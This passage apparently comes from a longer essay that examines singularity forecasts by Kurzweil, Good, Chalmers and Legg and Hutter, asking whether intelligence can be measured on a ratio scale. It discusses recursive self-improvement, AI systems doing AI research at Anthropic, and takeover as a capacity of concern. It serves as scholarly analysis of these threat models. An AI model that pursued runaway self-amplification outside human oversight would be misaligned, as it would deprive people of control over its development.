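Kurzweil distinguishes computing capacity from intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he writes that neither brain size nor computer capacity is "the sole determinant of intelligence", though both are enabling factors. In 2001 he called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for human-level ability. He added that people are intelligent in "diverse and subtle ways", including musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, physical movement and appropriate responses to emotion.

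This list counts against Müller's suggestion that Kurzweil treats intelligence as one-dimensional. But it also makes the factor of a billion harder to understand, because nobody has explained what it would mean to respond to other people's emotions a billion times as appropriately. Kurzweil often makes more modest comparisons when he describes the benefits of the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that people will be "funnier" and "better at music". We can understand both claims if we can rank people separately for humour and for music.

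In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares the best chips of 1972, which had 3,500 transistors, with those of 2022, which had 114 billion. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. He asks anyone who accepts it to specify a kind of intelligence that has grown this much, and to explain why more of it would bring the enormous powers they predict.

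Kurzweil has a partial answer. Since he considers hardware alone insufficient, he can say that extra transistors add only capacity until someone writes the right software, and that intelligence keeps pace with hardware only after that. An example in his 2024 book fits this answer. He credits a Google cloud computer of 2023 with 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, enough for 2,600 brains by his 2005 estimate, but does not suggest that it was as intelligent as 2,600 people.

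Suppose that the right software exists, and that a program running at 10¹⁶ cps can do everything on some agreed list as well as a typical person. The new computers built in one year in the mid-2040s could run 10¹⁹ copies of it, a billion for each of ten billion people. "A billion times" then has a clear meaning, because it is a ratio between two numbers of minds, and a count has a true zero. To make the comparison, we would only need to judge that one copy of the program matches one person at each ability on the list, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

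Kurzweil's count of calculations per second does not imply that any single mind will be a billion times as intelligent as a person. A large group of people can fail where one expert succeeds. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. The computing power Kurzweil predicts could instead run fewer copies of a human-level mind at higher speed, but this would yield only what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

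Even so, Kurzweil defines the singularity as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and 10¹⁹ new workers could well cause one. His argument also doesn't rest only on large numbers. In 2001 he argued that a computer with human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", because computers are faster than neurons, remember facts perfectly and share what they learn. For example, his team spent years training a computer to recognise continuous speech. Anyone could then load the trained patterns onto another computer in seconds, whereas each person who wants to learn French has to study it.

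This argument relies on dominance. A machine that matches people at every ability on the list and exceeds them in memory and speed dominates them, so nobody has to choose weights for the abilities. AI Impacts objects that a machine with some advantages over people may not be better overall. This objection is right about a lopsided machine, such as the imaginary system A, but does not apply to one that first matches people at every ability. The argument depends on software that can do this, which hardware forecasts do not predict.

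### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil's main answer in 2005 was that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain, studying it until they understood its methods well enough to use them in computers. He reported that the resolution of brain scans was doubling about every year and that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to use the brain's methods to match people where people were still superior, as in recognising patterns, and to add the strengths that computers already had, rather than simply copy one person's brain.

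It makes sense to talk about a scanner's resolution or a database's size doubling because both have units, but understanding has none. Doubling a library's stock of books on the brain does not by itself double anyone's understanding of it. Kurzweil argues that good models follow soon after good data, which may be true of a single region, but he needs the models by a particular date. AI Impacts points out that he expects the software to develop quickly without measuring its progress in years or comparing it with hardware progress.

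Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, criticised this part of the forecast in a 2011 article with Mark Greaves. He argued that scientists who study a complex natural system need ever more specialised knowledge to make further progress, which he called the "complexity brake". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought that progress on both the brain and AI algorithms was too slow to bring adequate understanding by 2045, and that it had not followed a reliable exponential curve in the past.

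Kurzweil replied the same month that the brain must be simpler to describe than it looks. Its design has to fit into the human genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression, and much of the brain repeats the same patterns. This limits the length of the design but does not show that scientists will work it out quickly. People took centuries to learn to play Go well, although its rules fit on a page. AI Impacts considered the dispute open and wanted more comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

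Allen's doubts about brain science have little force against recent AI methods, which do not depend on it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil attributes the recent breakthroughs to neural networks with many layers, which became practical in the mid-2010s once computing was cheap enough. These networks borrow a general idea from the brain, but engineers trained systems such as GPT-4 and Gemini on large amounts of data rather than building them from detailed brain scans. Kurzweil had considered something similar in 2001, when he suggested training parallel neural networks to understand language and then having computers read all the world's literature. He was wrong to treat brain scanning as the most promising route, but he was right that cheaper hardware would make better software possible.

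The same history is evidence against the idea that a given increase in computing power produces a fixed increase in intelligence. Kurzweil calculates that a given sum bought 2.8 billion times as much computing power in 2016 as in 1969. For much of that period, most researchers ignored the neural networks that would later succeed, and the extra power did little to improve them. Then the networks became practical and improved rapidly. More powerful hardware was necessary for that progress, but the 2.8 billion-fold increase does not measure how much the networks improved.

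### How far the date moves

Kurzweil admits that his estimate of the brain could be wrong by orders of magnitude, but says this would shift his dates by only a few years. His arithmetic is right as long as computing power keeps doubling quickly. If it doubles every year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by about 6.6 years, because a hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings. In his 2024 book, however, Kurzweil gives a longer doubling time of about sixteen months.

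| Change to the calculation | Shift if power doubles every year | Shift if power doubles every sixteen months |
|---|---|---|
| A brain needs 10¹⁴ cps instead of 10¹⁶ | 6.6 years earlier | 8.9 years earlier |
| A brain needs 10¹⁹ cps instead of 10¹⁶ | 10 years later | 13.3 years later |
| The threshold is a million times all human brains instead of a billion | 10 years earlier | 13.3 years earlier |
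| The threshold is equal to all human brains | 29.9 years earlier | 39.9 years earlier |

Both estimates of the brain in the table come from Kurzweil's own writings. In the question-and-answer text he mentions estimates a hundred times lower than his, and in the *Epilogue* he allows for as much as 10¹⁹ cps. He is also not always consistent about the total for all human brains. He puts it at 10²⁶ cps when he compares them with the one-kilogram computer. On the same page, he compares them with a computer the size of the universe, and the ratio he gives implies about 10³⁰ cps. The higher estimate of 10¹⁹ cps per brain would explain most of this difference.

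The choice of threshold can move the date further than any of these estimates. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold ratio should mark the singularity, and why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. It allows that the number might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should have happened. This criticism holds even if intelligence rises in exact proportion to hardware, because we would still have no reason to prefer a billion to a million or a thousand. Kurzweil would have to show how the effects on society depend on the amount of computing, but he offers only his judgement that the later amount is profound enough and the earlier one is not.

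AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares all living brains with one year's production of computers, when he should compare them with all the computers in use. This error is small. If production doubles every year, the computers from all earlier years add up to about as much as this year's output, so including them would at most double the total and bring the date forward by a year.

A larger problem is the speed of growth required between the two columns of the earlier table. Computing power per $1,000 has to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps, a factor of a billion, in about fourteen years. That takes thirty doublings, one every five to six months. In the question-and-answer text, Kurzweil says that computing power doubles about every year and will therefore rise a billionfold in thirty years. At that rate, if it reaches 10¹⁷ cps in 2031, it will not reach 10²⁶ until about 2061. Even under the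 2001 formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, the same increase takes 23 years.

Perhaps the starting figure is too low. Elsewhere in the same text, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy the capacity of a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10¹⁹ cps. Computing power would then have to double about every eight months to reach 10²⁶ cps by 2045. If it doubled every year, it would get there in 2053. Whichever starting figure we choose, the 2045 date requires growth to speed up.

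Computing power per dollar has so far grown more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He calculates that one dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is one doubling every sixteen months over eighteen years. Yearly doubling would have multiplied it by about 262,000, and the 2001 formula predicted a factor of about 220,000. He no longer describes the growth as a double exponential. On the radio programme Science Friday he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means the doubling time is constant.

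We can also compare the formula with a recent chip. In a 2024 talk reported by the broadcasting site NAB Amplify, Kurzweil credited a new Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second. He must have meant per dollar, the unit in his book's graph, since a whole chip does far more. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000. If the price has kept falling at the same rate, and we allow for inflation since 2001, the figure for 2026 is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵. The formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, about 45 times as much. It reaches the lower figure in 2021, so hardware is about five years behind the formula.

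Even this comparison favors the chips, because calculations differ. A chip does more of them per second when the numbers are shorter and less precise, and makers often advertise the speed for the shortest. Comparing a chip with a brain is even less exact, because nobody knows how many chip operations would do the work of one connection between neurons. Calculations per second form a ratio scale only if we count the same kind of calculation for everything we compare.

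If computing power keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps in the 2070s, about thirty years later than Kurzweil predicted. Spending ten times as much would bring the date forward by less than five years. This is the forecast's weakest point, and it is unrelated to the argument about scales of intelligence.

### A millionfold by the same year

Kurzweil still expects the singularity in 2045, but he has changed what he expects to happen then. According to *The Singularity is Nearer*, people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In 2005 the equivalent figure was a billion. The 10³⁵ cps he calculated, divided among ten billion people, gives each person the capacity of a billion brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes an earlier version of the forecast, in which people "multiply our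 effective intelligence a billion fold".

If Kurzweil means a single million, the threshold has fallen by a factor of a thousand while the date has stayed the same. With yearly doubling, the lower threshold should have brought the singularity forward by ten years. With the slower growth he now reports, a year's production of computers would not reach a million times the capacity of all human brains until about 2060, if spending stays at $1 trillion.

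The new forecast looks more realistic if it is about what one person could buy. If the trend of the last two decades continues from the chip of 2024, $1,000 will buy almost 3 × 10¹⁹ cps in 2045. The capacity of a million brains would then cost about $360,000 at 10¹⁶ cps per brain, or about $3,600 at the lower estimate of 10¹⁴. Many people could afford the lower price and some could afford the higher one, so a millionfold increase in computing power by 2045 is possible for at least some individuals, though whether anyone can connect that power to a living brain is a separate question.

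At the start of the 2024 book, Kurzweil states the forecast more carefully than he did in 2005. He writes that people will augment themselves with "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us", and that this will expand their intelligence profoundly. He gives a number for computing power but none for intelligence. In the second chapter, however, he predicts that we will "expand our intelligence millions-fold". In October 2025 he told an audience that by 2045 our intelligence "will expand a millionfold", according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* attributed the same forecast to him.

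Kurzweil could drop the number and still predict the event. A person who connects her brain to a computer and loses no ability in the process dominates her former self, as on Vinge's route through human enhancement. But this would be true whether she added the computing power of a thousand brains or a million, and at Kurzweil's current rate of growth the same money would buy the smaller amount about thirteen years sooner.

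## Good's and Chalmers's intelligence explosion, with and without a measure of intelligence

An intelligence explosion depends on the designers themselves getting better, whereas Kurzweil's forecast rests on a hardware trend that could continue even if engineers never became cleverer. I. J. Good described the process of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's short statement into an argument with numbered premises, then rewrote the argument so that it no longer mentions intelligence. Comparing his two versions is the most direct way to find out what a scale of intelligence adds to the forecast.

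### A machine that is better at everything

Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion by 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good (1962) argued that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then for many times the cost they could probably build one with that of a baby, and for slightly more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This version places a lizard, a baby and Newton in a single order, and the only distances between them are differences in cost, which have a unit.

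The better-known version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. The machine would outperform every person at every intellectual activity, including the best chess player at chess and the best composer at composing, so nobody has to decide how much chess counts against music. Good also compared the machines of his own day with people one ability at a time. In a remark that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces, he gave the machine the advantage in routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination.

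Good then points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

Only one of the activities in Good's definition, designing machines, matters to this step. A machine that did something else badly, such as comforting the bereaved, would not be ultraintelligent by that definition, but it could still design its successor. The other activities matter only to the conclusion that machines would surpass people in everything.

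Starting the sequence requires only a ranking of designers, not a measure of how much better one is than another. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is a better designer than they are. The best designer that M1 could build, M2, is then better than any that people could build. M2 is therefore better than M1, which people built. The same reasoning leads from M2 to M3, and every comparison concerns only skill at design.

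We can't infer from rank how far the sequence will go, because the improvements could shrink and approach a ceiling just above the human level. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences offered. In it, we train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect this to happen, and Chalmers suggests two reasons why it might not. We may be unable to train a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. When Good writes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumes that machine design is different.

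### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
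3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", which are disasters, bans, a lack of interest or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

Chalmers offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The simulation argument needs hardly any measurement, because an accurate simulation of a person's brain would have all of that person's abilities at the same level and would therefore match the person under any choice of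 weights.

Simulating brains does not by itself support the extension premise, however, because Chalmers bases that premise on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can refine the learning algorithm and train for longer. But beyond a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent, so simulation, the route to AI that best avoids the problem of weights, stops at the human level unless somebody finds a way to improve on the copy.

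The definition of AI+ also assumes that one human is the most intelligent. If a great mathematician and a great novelist each far surpass the other at their own work, perhaps neither is more intelligent overall. Good's wording avoids this difficulty because his machine has to beat each of them at both kinds of work.

To argue for amplification, Chalmers makes Good's reasoning precise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each system in the series creates the next, which is more intelligent by at least δ. If the series continues, it eventually reaches AI++. For it to continue, Chalmers needs a proportionality thesis, on which increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and diminishing returns the most serious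 structural threat to it.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because they require every step to be at least δ. He could not have given this reply with only a ranking of systems, because a ranking doesn't give the sizes of the gaps between them. Even with δ, McDermott could still doubt that each system could produce so large an improvement.

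### The mouse and the size of a gap

The comparison with a mouse in the definition of AI++ raises the same issue. Suppose we give a mouse a score of 1, the most intelligent human 100 and some machine 199. The machine is 99 points above the human, who is 99 points above the mouse, so it just qualifies as AI++. Now replace each score with its base-10 logarithm, which keeps the order. The mouse scores 0, the human 2 and the machine about 2.3. The machine is now only about 0.3 points above the human, who is 2 points above the mouse, so it no longer qualifies. It would need a score of 4, which corresponds to 10,000 on the original scale.

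Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version of it, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions well enough. He also suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. This excludes a series that never reaches AI++, but it requires a ratio scale.

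Someone could define superintelligence by naming a task, without measuring gaps in intelligence. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. We can tell whether a machine has reached this standard without a scale of intelligence, and the speed-up, about 158 million times, is a ratio of two times. He adds that such a being would be as far above us as we are above a dog, if not a mouse. That comparison would require measuring gaps in intelligence, but the forecast would be just as striking without it.

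Chalmers acknowledges that the three-premise argument assumes "that there is such a thing as intelligence" and that we can compare it between systems, since otherwise the notions of AI+ and AI++ would not make sense. He also supposes that some measure assigns a value to every system, but he calls this a simplifying assumption and removes it later in the paper.

### The explosion without intelligence

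Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, and others doubt that a concept which works for humans extends to machines. To satisfy both, Chalmers replaces intelligence with cognitive capacities, by which he means specific abilities that we can compare between systems. He needs three assumptions about them:

- There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. A system with more of G is also better, in at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G.
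- People can create systems that have more of G than they do.
- There is a capacity we care about, H, that rises with G. Large enough increases in G must always produce at least some small increase in H.

G then explodes, and H increases with it, unless a defeater intervenes. In the original argument, intelligence played both roles. In one of Chalmers's examples of the new argument, G is programming ability and H is a specific reasoning ability.

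We can follow his formal proof with numbers, taking G to be skill at AI research. We give people a score of 100, and G′ is the score of the best researcher that a given system can create.

1. People can create a system that scores 110, so their G′ is 110.
2. They create it. The new system has 1.1 times their skill.
3. By the definition of self-amplification, G′ must rise by at least the same factor as G. The new system's G′ is therefore at least 1.1 × 110, or 121.
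4. The new system creates one that scores 121, whose own G′ is at least 133.1, and so on.

Each generation multiplies the score by at least 1.1, so a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. The process only has to last for as many generations as the forecast requires, so, as Chalmers notes, it doesn't have to continue forever.

This version still requires measuring G on a ratio scale, because step 3 compares ratios. Chalmers says that numbers measure a capacity if they put systems in the right order, and adds in parentheses that one might also require them to reflect its degrees. The proof depends on that extra requirement. If we replaced the scores in the example with their logarithms, the systems would stay in the same order, but G′ would no longer rise in proportion to G.

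Still, a ratio scale is much easier to find for one ability than for minds. We could measure how long a system takes to complete a given research project, or how much computing power it needs to train another system to a given standard. Both quantities have a true zero. Müller's objection concerns a ranking of all intelligent agents, but this argument requires ranking only AI researchers.

A laboratory can tell which of two AI systems is the better AI researcher by finding out whose work leads to the better system, even if one codes better and the other chooses better experiments. A critic might object that AI research involves several abilities, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that we seem to need weights for them to compare the systems. But the outcome determines how much each ability counts, whereas intelligence as a whole has no comparable test.

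The measure of H can be weaker, little more than a ranking of systems, because we only have to know whether they pass a given level of H once their G is high enough.

### What the correlation premise has to establish

On their own, the assumptions about G would give us only machines that are extremely good at making machines that are good at making machines. Anything else people hope for or fear from a singularity depends on the correlation premise, which links G to H. Chalmers lists some capacities that people care about, including the capacities to do science, create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves. For example, being happy does not make a person good at making even happier people.

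In the formal version, the premise is that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. The premise has to hold only for the line of systems that starts with us, or for one type of system within that line, not for all possible minds.

The premise also sets no minimum speed for H's growth. Suppose H gains one point for every tenfold increase in G. If each generation improves G by 10%, a tenfold increase takes about 24 generations. Research skill would explode while H climbed slowly, and the premise would still be true. A forecast of a sudden change in H needs a much tighter link between G and H than the one in the proof.

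The link could also fail completely. H might not depend on research skill at all, or it might rise for a while and then reach a ceiling, as weather forecasting may do because tiny errors in the initial measurements grow quickly. Progress in H might also depend on something that better AI research cannot supply, such as the results of a ten-year medical trial. Evidence from people does not settle whether the link holds. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor, but Chalmers warns that correlations among humans need not hold in artificial systems.

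In the following example, people score 5 for both AI research and settling disputes. Each generation of machines is 10% better at research than the last, but all of them score 4 for settling disputes.

| | AI research | Settling disputes | Composite, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Generation 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Generation 10 | 13.0 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Generation 25 | 54.2 | 4 | 29.1 |
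| Generation 49 | 533.6 | 4 | 268.8 |

By generation 49, the composite score is more than fifty times the human one, and someone who relied on it would announce a superintelligence. Yet the machines are still worse than people at settling disputes and have never dominated people. Giving research a lower weight only delays the announcement. If research counts for 1% of the composite, the machines' score overtakes the human one in generation 32.

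The composite is also misleading at the start. Generation 1 scores below people, so by this measure there is no AI+ yet, even though the process has begun. Chalmers similarly says that a system with far lower overall intelligence than ours could start an explosion, provided it could improve itself or design better systems.

Chalmers has a good answer to the flat column. G does not have to raise H directly if it raises the ability to create systems with H. The researchers of generation 25 may be poor at settling disputes, but perhaps they could build a separate system that is excellent at it. Chalmers makes this suggestion about happiness, which he thinks is unlikely to rise with design skill, although the ability to create happy systems might.

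This answer works only if the researchers choose to build the other system and their limited skill was what held it back. If people will not accept a machine's judgement in a quarrel, a better machine may not help. Chalmers leaves open how strong the correlation is, but suspects it will be strong enough to make an explosion interesting. His suspicion seems reasonable for mathematics, software and chip design, where the work resembles AI research and a computer can check many of the results. It is much less certain for abilities that depend on slow experiments or on other people's consent.

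If one quantity lay behind every ability, a machine that gained more of it would improve at everything, and nobody would have to defend the correlation premise. Without that quantity, a forecaster has to make the case for each ability separately. The original argument also requires this work because, as Chalmers observes, a rise in intelligence would interest us only if it brought a rise in the particular abilities we care about.

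### Culture, simulation and measures made by humans

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper in 2012. Chalmers counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical of a singularity and another three as mildly so.

Chris Nunn, a psychiatrist and firm sceptic, thought that intelligence is more than processing information and feared that AI would lack culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could surround an AI system with other intelligent systems, or simulate a cultural environment along with a brain. He added that none of his premises equates intelligence with information processing.

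Nunn's point makes it harder to give a single mind a score of its own, because much of what a person can do depends on books, colleagues and institutions. It weakens the argument about G less. We can treat an AI laboratory, with its staff, computers and records, as a whole and measure how good it is at producing better AI.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a milder sceptic, raised a problem that doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. He argued that if a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and we are probably living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who would destroy us before we created a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers answered that such beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, in huge batches, and could keep the simulations from causing any harm outside. In any case, he claims only that there will be superintelligence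 in the absence of defeaters, and the destruction of the world is a defeater.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise would be so centred on humans that it would distort what they were trying to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter, and that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

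These replies are stronger when we apply them to different capacities. A human-centred measure suits H, since H is by definition something we care about. It may not suit G, because scores on a test of tact and a sense of humour might be poor predictors of who can build a better AI system. Dennett's objection has some force if we have to use a single measure of intelligence for both. If we measure them separately, we can choose a measure of H because it reflects our interests and a measure of G because it predicts the next generation of machines.

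Chalmers went back to using a scale, IQ, when he answered Hanson. Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to superintelligence anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and Chalmers calculated that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but not for AI++. The calculation treats IQ as an interval scale and extends it far beyond the people for whom psychologists designed the tests. He could have made the same reply without the calculation by saying that these trends are too slow.

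### Strong and weak versions

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that speed and intelligence both become infinite. Chalmers describes how this could happen. Suppose a machine takes two years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same in half the time its predecessor took. The times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many generations. He accepts that the laws of physics probably rule this out. Calculating the four years only requires adding times, but "10% more intelligent" requires a ratio scale of intelligence, or of some narrower capacity that replaces it.

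A much weaker hypothesis is that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This can be true even if no machine is more intelligent overall than a person, and even if progress may later slow down. Rapid progress implies a rate, but each technology can be measured in its own units, such as the cost of a solar panel or the computing power needed to train a given system. A single scale is needed only to give one figure for the progress of all technology, as Kurzweil wanted to do.

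The weak version is also easier to check while events are under way. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposes informing the public by tracking three quantities rather than by testing intelligence. One of the three is how much AI research AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. It did none of the work with full autonomy.

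According to IT之家, Anthropic produced the figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the degree of automation from 0 to 5. These grades are ordinal and the 26% is a share of work, so neither required anyone to decide whether Claude was more intelligent than an engineer.

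The share is an imperfect guide to G. Claude models graded Claude's contribution, and the share would change if Anthropic counted some tasks more heavily than others. It also cannot rise above 100%, however much better the systems become. Most importantly, a laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still progress slowly, whereas self-amplification requires that better systems create better successors.

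METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the public evidence is limited, because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative.

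Unlike the share of work, METR's estimate relies on a single score. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number (*Epoch AI*). "Twice the pace" means twice as many points in the same time, so it requires an interval scale. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests.

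A laboratory could track the same effect without an index by choosing one demanding test and recording each month how much computing power its AI researchers need to train a system that passes it. If that amount halved every year at first and later every six months, the AI researchers would be improving at their work at an increasing rate, whether or not they were becoming more intelligent.

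## Hutter's formal measure of intelligence and whether growth depends on the unit

Chalmers avoided defining intelligence by moving his argument to narrower capacities. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) instead defined it with a formula that gives every possible agent a single number. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Legg and Hutter count putting different agents "on a single scale" as a merit of their formula, which is the best-known attempt to supply the ranking that Müller's objection denies.

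### The formula

Legg and Hutter compared definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score of the agent π. An environment μ is any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate. At each step it sends the agent an observation and a reward. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score.

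There are infinitely many environments, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, and Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that guess sensibly.

The following example has only three environments, with much shorter programs than real ones would need.

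| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The specialist scores 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/32, or about 0.18. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score low too, because it plays superb chess and can do nothing else. Neither agent in the table dominates the other, but the formula can rank any two agents because it gives each a single number. That number is a composite score whose weights come from the lengths of programs.

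Simple environments largely determine an agent's score. Perfect chess adds only 0.03 to the specialist's score, and the generalist could gain as much by collecting an extra 0.06 in the one-button game. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. This matters for the singularity because designing a computer is presumably a complex task, and an agent could become far better at it while its score hardly changed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple ones more weight.

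Nobody can calculate the exact score of a real agent, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank. Because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The formula therefore defines a human level, but nobody can use it to determine when a machine has passed that level.

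### The highest possible score

In the example, an agent that collected every reward would score 0.78, only 1.3 times as much as the generalist. When the sum covers all computable environments, AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. AIXI considers every environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score.

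They also show that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, since one environment always gives the full reward and another never gives any. With a symmetrical choice of weights, an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. If people score higher than that, nothing could be twice as intelligent as a person on this measure, let alone a billion times. A believer in the singularity may fairly reply that ratios of these scores mean little, but claims about "orders of magnitude" would then need some other scale.

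### A different computer, a different ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the computer that defines the language the reference machine. A program for one machine will run on another if a translator comes with it, so changing machines can lengthen the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. But a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

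Suppose that on another reference machine chess takes 1 bit, the one-button game 3 bits and the alternating game 4 bits. The weights are now 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist scores 0.54 and the generalist 0.20, so their order has reversed although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that this could happen, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter later proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the maximum score. For the agent that does nothing, this is a machine on which a very short program produces a world where any action leads to zero reward forever. On another machine, AIXI scores almost 0, while other agents score almost 1. The same method can reverse the order of any two agents that ever act differently after the same events.

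It is easy to put all agents in a single order, and there are infinitely many ways to do so. Müller's objection therefore has to be that the formula gives no reason to prefer one of these orders to the rest. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) attributes this problem to the habit of treating software as intelligent in its own right. What a program achieves depends on the interpreter that runs it, so a claim about the intelligence of the program alone is subjective.

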